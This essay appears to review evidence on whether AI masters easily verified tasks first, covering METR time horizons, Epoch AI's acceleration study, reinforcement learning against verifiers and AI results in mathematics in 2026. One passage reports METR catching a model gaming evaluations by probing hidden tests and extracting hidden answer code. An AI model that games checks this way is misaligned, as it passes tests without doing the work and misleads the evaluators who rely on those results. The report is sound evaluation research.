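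*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) objects that nobody has tested the pattern. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, so the tasks that remain will show that what is hard for people is easy for AI, whatever is true of tasks in general. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012.

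The same objection applies to verifier's law. People who discuss it tend to cite checkable tasks that AI has mastered and hard-to-check tasks that it hasn't. If they overlook the exceptions, the law will look stronger than it is.

### Length, missing context and new ideas

Long tasks give an AI more chances to make a fatal mistake. If length mainly determined the order, AI would master short tasks that are hard to check before long ones that are easy to check. Greenblatt's very large software projects seem to be evidence against this, but the evidence is weak if the projects split into many short tasks.

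Missing context may be a more serious rival explanation. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner asked whether someone could paste everything relevant to a task into the model's input. Toner gave the example of a colleague who manages finances at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward computer systems, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception. Little of this is written down in one place, whereas a codebase is already text.

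Missing context and ease of checking lead to different predictions for work like this. An accountant can often tell quickly whether a payment went to the right budget, so a developer could build a verifier for much of the work. But a model trained in a copy of one university's systems might be of little use at another. If context is the main obstacle, giving a model better access to records and conversations should help even without any new reward.

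Some people think the order in which AI masters tasks depends mostly on how much each task requires new ideas. In Khire's paraphrase of an October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that models struggled to write code unlike anything written before and were bad at very novel work in general. If this view is right, AI should be late to solve open problems in mathematics, even with a proof checker available. But Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 paper reporting that an AI system found five apparently new solutions to problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has solved many more open problems since. In mathematics, at least, ease of checking has been a better predictor than the need for new ideas.

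### Digital access

Software can run in thousands of identical copies, and a developer can reset each one in moments. Robots are expensive, wear out, and need someone to reset the room. Toner's comparison of research laboratories shows the same difference within a single field. Machines can already mix some materials and measure their properties automatically, but her husband's chemistry research involves building parts by hand and working out why they don't quite fit.

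Digital access overlaps with checkability, since Wei's condition of speed and Karpathy's condition of resettability both favour software. But judging a result can be separated from getting another chance to practise. A camera might show at once whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, while shaking the shirt out and trying again takes much longer. A business strategy is just a document, but it may take years to find out whether it was any good. If digital access matters more than checkability, AI should become good at business strategy before it becomes good at folding shirts.

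Access can also affect where people use AI, apart from what it can do. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says the harm caused by errors explains many of the gaps in how well agents work. He finds tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. Toner adds that AI is harder to use where hackers or military opponents are trying to make it fail.

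### Why the causes are hard to separate

Mathematics and programming are the main evidence for verifier's law, but they also have nearly all the features that the other explanations cite. People have written huge amounts about both. Both are digital and recent in evolutionary terms, and their problems often come with most of the information needed to solve them. Programming is also very valuable commercially. According to Khire, Karpathy attributes AI's skill with code to verifiable rewards, but also to code being pure text and to the good tools programmers already had for handling it.

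Lab attention is especially hard to separate from checkability because easy checking may help AI master a task by leading labs to work on it. Suppose labs build training environments for 80% of checkable tasks and 10% of other tasks, and AI masters 90% of tasks with an environment and 20% of those without, regardless of how easy they are to check. AI will then master 76% of the checkable tasks and 27% of the others. A researcher who compares only tasks with environments will find 90% in both groups and may conclude that checkability doesn't matter, even though labs built most of those environments because the tasks were easy to check.

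Commercial value can attract attention to a task whether or not anyone can check the results. A fair comparison of tasks should therefore hold commercial value constant, but not the attention a task receives because it is easy to check.

Cases where the explanations disagree are more useful. The table gives a plausible reading of whether each one predicts that AI would learn the task early or late:

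| Task | Ease of checking | Human data | Lab attention | Moravec's paradox | Length and context | Digital access | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess played by a language model | Early | Early, once training includes many games | Late, unless a lab takes an interest | Early | Early | Early | Large gain by GPT-4, after OpenAI added games |
| Translation between major languages | Late | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early |
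| Translation into a low-resource language | Late | Late | Late | Early | Early | Early | Later than for major languages |
| Household robotics | Mixed | Late | Mixed | Late | Mixed | Late | Late |
| Esoteric programming language | Early | Late | Late | Early | Early | Early | Late |
| Writing a good novel | Late | Early | Mixed | Early | Late | Early | No agreed measure |

Human data is the best predictor in this table, matching all five tasks that have a clear result. Ease of checking does poorly, with wrong predictions for the major languages and the esoteric programming languages. But the sample is biased, because most of these tasks were included as possible exceptions to verifier's law. Human data explains some other cases less well, such as R1-Zero's large gains in competition mathematics without any new human solutions to imitate.

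When people can't agree on what counts as good, as with novels, it is hard to say whether AI has mastered the task. The tasks that would best test the law therefore often have the least clear results.

### A comparison that would isolate checkability

Ideally, researchers would collect tasks that match in human data, length, context, digital access and commercial value. They would choose at random which ones get a good verifier, then spend the same amount training on the rest by other means. The random choice matters because labs otherwise build verifiers for tasks they already care about. People who didn't know which tasks had verifiers would judge the results.

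Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, ran a smaller experiment that comes fairly close. They rewrote programming problems so that every solution reads text and prints text. One verifier could then test programs in almost any language, and adding OCaml or Fortran took about an hour each. They used it to train Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 5,369 problems in each of five less common languages. The model's scores on a separate set of problems rose in all five:

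| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% |
| R | 10% | 15% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% |

The amount of human-written code in these languages hadn't changed. In Fortran, only 0.09% of the original model's attempts at the training problems succeeded. The model made a group of 32 attempts at each problem, so at most about 3% of the groups would have contained a success at the start, but that was enough for learning to begin.

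The experiment also compared practice with imitation. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote Fortran solutions to nearly 2,000 of the problems, and the small model learned to copy them. It reached only 3%, against 15% for the version that practised with the verifier. The larger model scored 12%, so the small model surpassed it through practice. This is good evidence that a verifier can make up for poor examples. It doesn't show that practising with a verifier works better than copying good examples, since the larger model was weak at Fortran.

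Two even smaller models didn't improve at all, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. Fortran programs were also as easy to test before the experiment as after it. The difference was that somebody built the environment and trained a model in it, so the result shows the value of using a check but can't separate that from the value of giving Fortran more attention. A closer test of Wei's claim would put equal effort into Fortran work that has reliable tests and Fortran work that doesn't, such as making old programs easier to read.

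## The view that the gap is temporary

Many machine-learning researchers accept that AI became good at checkable tasks first but expect it to become good at most other tasks soon afterwards. They think developers will find ways to grade more kinds of work automatically, or that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks how far each of these will go. She thinks AI can keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of them works well.

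### Grading more kinds of work

Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. A series of reactions either will or won't produce a certain chemical, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out. Writing a poem that fits a set of constraints has no single right answer, yet it is fairly easy to check whether the poem fits them. Automatic grading may therefore become possible for some kinds of writing before it does for laboratory chemistry.

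The most flexible option is to use a language model as the grader. This may work even if the model can't do the task well itself, just as Toner can tell a professional logo from an amateur one despite being a terrible designer. But the grader's scores may not match what people care about, so developers have to test where the method works. Toner cites a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which models become good enough at judging subjective qualities to help train AI on many more tasks.

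Users could also supply the grades by marking each job an agent does as a success or a failure. When Toner wrote, agents weren't useful enough for companies to collect much of this data. Coding agents now are, though these grades only record whether the user was satisfied, which is a noisier signal than a good test.

### Carrying skills over

If skills carry over well to other tasks, developers won't need to grade most tasks at large scale. Toner notes that models trained heavily on mathematics and code have learned to notice some of their mistakes and try again, and to split a problem into smaller parts. Both habits should help in almost any subject. Even before this kind of training, researchers had found that adding code to the training text made models better at logic problems outside programming.

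Outsiders often can't tell which route produced a gain. OpenAI trained Deep Research, its web-research agent, by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner wasn't sure whether the company had found a way to grade web research automatically at large scale, or whether practice in mathematics and programming had made the underlying model so quick to learn that a little training on browsing was enough.

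She guesses that automatic grading will spread to only a small proportion of the tasks people want AI to do, but that skills will carry over well enough for AI to learn many of the others from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples. She doesn't know how broad each set of examples could be. One set might cover everything a personal assistant does, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported for training environments, a set of 1,000 examples would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A lab could easily afford that for a whole occupation, but a thousand narrower sets could cost up to $2 billion.

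### Anthropic's single curve

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the company's own data to argue that AI progress is unlikely to stall. It says every capability Anthropic can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve".

By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up from about 26% half a year earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The tasks were open-ended in the sense that nobody had specified the problem clearly, but the result of such a task can still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix. An engineer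 can check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crash. The evidence on code quality is weaker because it comes from staff opinion. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic's test of research judgment is more relevant. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. The test suggests that models' judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'.

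None of this shows that the results follow a single curve. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Claude's average speedup on a checkable test of making code run faster rose from threefold to 52-fold. A win rate can't rise seventeenfold from 51%, so the two results need a common scale before anyone can say they follow the same curve. The claim also leaves out whatever Anthropic can't measure, which probably includes much of the work that is hardest to check. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher. It also suggests that AI may be bad at such judgment for a time and then get good at it, as happened with explaining jokes.

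The gap would remain even if AI improved at the same rate on both kinds of task. Suppose a model can do checkable tasks that take a person 16 hours and hard-to-check tasks that take one hour, and both limits double every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic gives for software tasks. The model will need 16 months to reach 16-hour tasks that are hard to check, and by then its limit on checkable tasks will have risen to 256 hours. AI could soon be good enough at both kinds of work and still be far better at the checkable kind.

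### Ord on asking the right questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can find important new questions or open new fields. His view gives a reason to expect AI to progress differently on some skills.

He first argues that there are too many possible questions to search one by one. The mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Adding a program that could recognize a good question wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't have time to look at every candidate. Mathematicians somehow find important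 questions while generating at most a tiny fraction of the unimportant ones.

Ord says there is no good benchmark for this skill, and so no good training data or verifiable reward for it. He finds it hard to see why models would have the skill unless they picked it up incidentally from mathematical texts or from practice at proofs. His reasoning is close to that behind verifier's law, but it allows for the skill to carry over from other training. Ord also says AI may take over this work too, perhaps very quickly.

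Anthropic's test doesn't settle whether the gap is temporary, because a judge could see by the end of a session whether a suggested next step would have helped, while the value of a new field may take decades to become clear.

### Progress that a pass-or-fail test misses

AI can also improve at a task for years before anyone notices. In the test mentioned earlier, 12 models tried to write code that reproduced an AI safety experiment. The code had to train a judge, a small image classifier that recognizes handwritten digits from only six pixels. It also had to run a debate in which two players took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

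GPT-4 got neither part right. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to build a genuine debate game, succeeding in one of its three attempts. Its successor o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two players cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts worked.

Success can seem sudden even when models have been meeting more of the requirements for years, because a model succeeds only if it meets all of them. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements, independently of the others. If that chance is 70%, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 23% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 75% of the time.

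The task would have looked untrainable in 2023 only because the attempts were too poor to rank. The researcher who ran the test suspects that people make a similar mistake today when they find each new model's research ideas unusable and conclude that nothing has improved.

That may be right, but the 14 requirements could be written only because the original experiment already existed. Nobody has a comparable list for an idea that would start a new line of research. The example weakens one argument for a lasting gap, but it doesn't show that models are making hidden progress on that kind of research.

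### Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw the labs' spending on training environments as a sign that AI wasn't close to human-level learning. These environments taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that such training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't imminent if they won't.

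Patel gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job, such as identifying macrophages on slides prepared the way one laboratory does it. He accepted that it makes sense to teach models common tools once, but thought most jobs depend too much on company-specific skills for that to be enough.

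A commenter on the essay suggested a way out of the dilemma. A large group of AI agents could notice which skills they lacked, build their own environments and train in them. They might need a thousand times as much experience as a person but still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't teach the agents to win a war, since they can't practise in a thousand different wars.

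In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give AI that ability. By November 2026, he had largely accepted the idea. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the subject's most famous open questions.

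AI could also first master AI research, where many results are checkable, and then invent systems that learn other work more easily, a route that Toner's questions don't directly cover. Patel quotes Ord's doubts and replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He also thinks that skill matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while AI labs mainly want models that are smarter or cheaper to train, and they can measure both.

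Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, responds to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy aims into measures that a model can't game. He answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But a model could do well on both and still be bad at editing video, which Patel says GPT-6 can't do for him. His argument therefore still depends on improvements spreading from what labs measure to what they don't. He points out that this has happened before, since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees that automating AI research would be enough for superintelligence.

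### Longer timelines

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation hosted by Patel, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself for long with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

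These dates are only indirect evidence of when AI will master hard-to-check tasks. Full automation depends on the job that takes longest to automate, so AI could master most of those tasks long before 2040. Erdil's doubts are a stronger objection to Patel's route than to better graders or carry-over from current training.

Ord describes a different source of delay in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He thinks even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, suited to an entry-level job but not to running Apple. It would lack relationships and knowledge of the company's culture, and running more copies can't give it experience of events that haven't happened yet. He thinks reaching a senior level could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

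### What the three views predict

The view that the gap is temporary needs a deadline, because without one its defenders can always say that AI will master the remaining tasks later. It also requires either that skills carry over strongly from tasks that are easy to verify to tasks that are hard to verify, or that there are good graders for the hard ones, but not necessarily both. The table gives a plausible reading of what each view predicts.

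| Disputed point | Ease of checking sets the order | Other causes set the order | The gap is temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 2024 to 2026 | Largest on checkable tasks | Largest where data, investment or digital access was greatest | Largest on checkable tasks at first, with others starting to catch up |
| Games, simulators and robots before language models | Fast progress wherever practice was quick and scores were clear | Uneven progress even among tasks with clear scores | No firm prediction, since these systems had few general skills to carry over |
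| Checkable tasks AI was slow to master | Rare, except where almost every attempt failed | Common where data, context or investment was lacking | Possible, but the delays should be short once models sometimes succeed |
| Skills learned early from human examples | Few, and generally weaker than checkable skills | Many, wherever good examples were plentiful | Many, and useful as a base for later training |
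| Carry-over to hard-to-check tasks | Limited | Strongest between tasks that need similar knowledge | Strong, unless better graders make up for it |
| Rubrics and model graders | Useful only where their scores are reliable | Less useful than better data or context | Good enough for most tasks, unless carry-over makes up for them |
| Benchmarks | Overstate general progress by favouring checkable tasks | Overstate progress on familiar, self-contained tasks | May hide early progress on hard-to-check tasks |
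| Jobs | Those with easily checked results go first | Digital, well-documented and valuable work goes first | Easily checked work goes first, with most other office work soon after |
| Dangerous capabilities | Finding software flaws comes well before long-term strategy | The order depends on the data and access each one needs | Most arrive within a few years of each other |

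## Where the gains of 2024 to 2026 fell

If ease of checking decides which tasks AI masters first, progress should have sped up most on checkable tasks once developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on them, which they did from 2024 onwards. People who think the gap between checkable tasks and others is temporary expect the same early pattern, so this evidence can't separate their view from verifier's law. It can show whether either view explains the gains better than data, lab attention or access does.

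### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1 and one of the first reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a blind comparison with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. People preferred o1-preview's answers by a large margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, the full version of o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o.

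Verifier's law predicts this pattern. People judged the writing and the mathematics in the same way, so automatic scoring can't have produced the difference. But a long chain of reasoning may help more with a calculation than with a personal letter, whatever the model trained on. OpenAI also said little about the training, so outsiders can't tell how much of it used verifiers.

DeepSeek published far more about R1-Zero. The model's fivefold rise on AIME must have come from reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, because the company added no other training to the base model. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero was weak at writing and at answering general questions, and blamed the narrow focus on reasoning tasks. The model also sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. These results are good evidence that training against a verifier produces large gains on the tasks it covers, but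 weaker evidence that writing is hard to train, because DeepSeek didn't try to train the model to write.

### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Two models can't establish that the overall pace of progress changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this with four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that a constant doubling time gives a straight line
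- a mathematics index, built from problem sets that range from school competitions to research level
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI had to put easy and hard problems on one scale. Otherwise a model that went from 95% to 97% on an easy test would seem to have hardly improved, even if it had become much better at hard problems. The researchers used a standard formula from educational testing:

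chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance. The researchers estimated all these numbers together from the models' results.

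They then fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models may start higher and improve at a different rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | The rate may change once, at a date the data determine |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
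| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Progress that speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Progress that becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more result to the early set and repeated. They chose in advance to focus on errors over the next six months. They also checked whether removing a single result would change which curve came first, and prepared the data in four different ways. The main conclusions stayed the same.

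Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the curve that treated reasoning models separately predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several of the other accelerating curves predicted about as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused the speedup.

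On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This fits poorly with verifier's law, because a program can score WeirdML just as it scores other coding tasks. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual limits may be responsible. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and the labs haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. If so, the gains depended on what labs chose to train, as Karpathy's "labs care" condition implies. Five attempts also limit the cycle of testing and repair that Greenblatt thinks makes agents so good at checkable software. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real acceleration.

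Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy to check and which labs had targeted. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up. The study found acceleration where verifier's law predicts it, but it had no measure of hard-to-check work, so it could not test whether progress there was slower, as the law also predicts.

### How fast time horizons grew

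METR's figures now extend well beyond the period Epoch AI studied. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time has fallen in stages. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt gave separate estimates for 2024 and the first part of 2025. The last column below converts each doubling time into yearly growth:

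| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

Ease of verification suggested where the gains of 2025 would come, but not how large they would be. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for even faster progress that year, particularly on easily verified programming tasks. He thought horizons might reach eight hours by August if labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

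Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of their exact length. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the exact time the task takes humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to account for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and METR's use of estimates for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

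If the human times for all tasks are wrong by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. For example, if horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, they double three times. If the true human times are all 2.3 times as long, horizons rise from 2.3 hours to 18.4, which is still three doublings. The growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, which could happen because METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks. If a typical professional would need twice as long as METR's recruits on the eight-hour tasks, but the same time on the one-hour tasks, the true rise is from one hour to 16, or four doublings. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

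The 27-hour figure is probably less certain than the horizons in that analysis. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most human times in METR's new suite are estimates. If the estimates are all off by a factor of 2.3, the real figure could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

Estimates of models' time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks and statistical methods. When METR (2026) enlarged its earlier suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. That made estimates for the best models more precise, though 31 is still few. By March 2026, METR (2026) was warning that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, because the best models could do most of the suite. Correcting one statistical mistake had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with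 less effect on older ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts.

The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found can't explain the recent acceleration. The best models had already passed the unusually easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by early 2025, so each later doubling should have been harder, but doublings came faster.

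Cheating is a bigger problem for the interpretation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Unless evaluators look for cheating, some apparent progress on checkable tasks may therefore be progress at passing the check without doing the work.

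### Greenblatt's 20-fold gap

METR's suite may understate how good AI has become at the most easily checked work. In the Redwood Research essay on very large software tasks, Greenblatt compares the suite with software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. He estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on these tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer, and thinks more than 100 times is plausible. As of March 2026, he put the horizon on these tasks between a month and several years.

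Greenblatt based this partly on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. Agents using his own coordinating software did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. In one, their version in some respects beat or nearly matched a large commercial program, though it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions and had to remind the agents to keep going and clean up their code. He also relied on a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely on its own, on cybersecurity results, and on work that METR and Epoch AI had not yet published.

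The agents did much worse when he asked them to improve an AI system that people had already optimized well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. This task was also easy to check, but it depended on finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. The comparison suggests that the 20-fold gap reflects both easy checking and little need for new ideas.

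The estimate also depends strongly on how reliable the agents have to be. Greenblatt thinks the horizon at 90% success is far shorter, and he expected it to still be closer to hours or days than to months at the end of 2026. Two projects and a collection of other people's demonstrations are too little evidence for a precise ratio, but they make it hard to believe that the best AI's horizons on this kind of software were only hours long, as they were on METR's suite.

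Greenblatt also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together with the 20-fold figure, this implies a gap of about 40 to 60 times between the software tasks that are easiest to check and ordinary work at an AI company. He suggests that AI's judgment is improving relatively slowly because it depends mainly on training on text, except in subjects where labs use a lot of reinforcement learning. He guesses that progress from training on text is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

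### Mathematics, computer science and physics in 2026

By late 2026 AI was producing new research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them.

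Only about 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes the proof-checking language Lean. For each of the other 400 or so, somebody has to read the argument, which can take an expert days or longer. Much of this mathematics was therefore hard to check in the form it appeared. Defenders of verifier's law can plausibly reply that the model may have learned from checkable problems and then applied the skill more widely, but that explanation depends on carry-over as well as on ease of checking.

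AI is also making proofs easier to check. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18 and had a version in Lean the next day. If translation into Lean becomes this quick for most proofs, much more of mathematics will be easy to check.

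On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each of n variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no such c exists. An internal Claude model found its core with no human input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's proof, which came with a version in Lean, and notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

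The next month brought a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

Progress has been just as striking on theoretical physics problems with definite answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions, so an answer key for research-level work can be less reliable than the model it is used to grade.

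These results fit the prediction that AI will be very good at subjects with checkable answers. They also count against the view that the order in which AI masters tasks depends mainly on how much each task requires new ideas. But people had already posed the problems and clearly defined the physics calculations, so the results provide little evidence about AI's ability to find important questions, which Ord considers so difficult.

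### What the timing says about the cause

Ease of checking alone can't explain why these gains came when they did. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been about as easy to check in 2020 as in 2026, and programmers had tests long before coding agents. The gains came after models became good enough to succeed sometimes and labs then did large amounts of training against verifiers. This fits the account of reinforcement learning in which a verifier is useless until some attempts pass. It also leaves a large role for the human text that made the models good enough for some attempts to pass.

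Epoch AI points out that within the same few months of 2024, labs used more reinforcement learning, models began writing long chains of reasoning, and companies spent more computing power on each answer. The last two changes may also help most on checkable tasks, since a model can use the extra computing power to try an answer, check it and try again. A graph of progress over time can't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

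A later acceleration probably has another cause, AI's help with AI research. METR assessed this effect at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't judge this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, recent gains on checkable tasks are partly due to faster AI research overall. Ease of checking may still matter indirectly, since AI can help most with the parts of research that it can test.

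To separate these causes, researchers need to compare how the rate of progress changed on both kinds of task. Suppose progress on checkable tasks, measured on a common scale, rose from 10 points a year before 2024 to 25 points a year afterwards. If progress on hard-to-check tasks rose from 10 to 12, causes that help both kinds equally can explain only about 2 of the 15 extra points. If it also rose to 25, either a general cause was responsible or skills carried over almost completely from checkable tasks.

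### A comparison series for hard-to-check tasks

Nobody has a good enough record of hard-to-check work to make this comparison. METR has too few judgment tasks to calculate a growth rate, though the best models have improved at designing evaluations over the past year. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of the model's performance on a task about training a small language model quickly.

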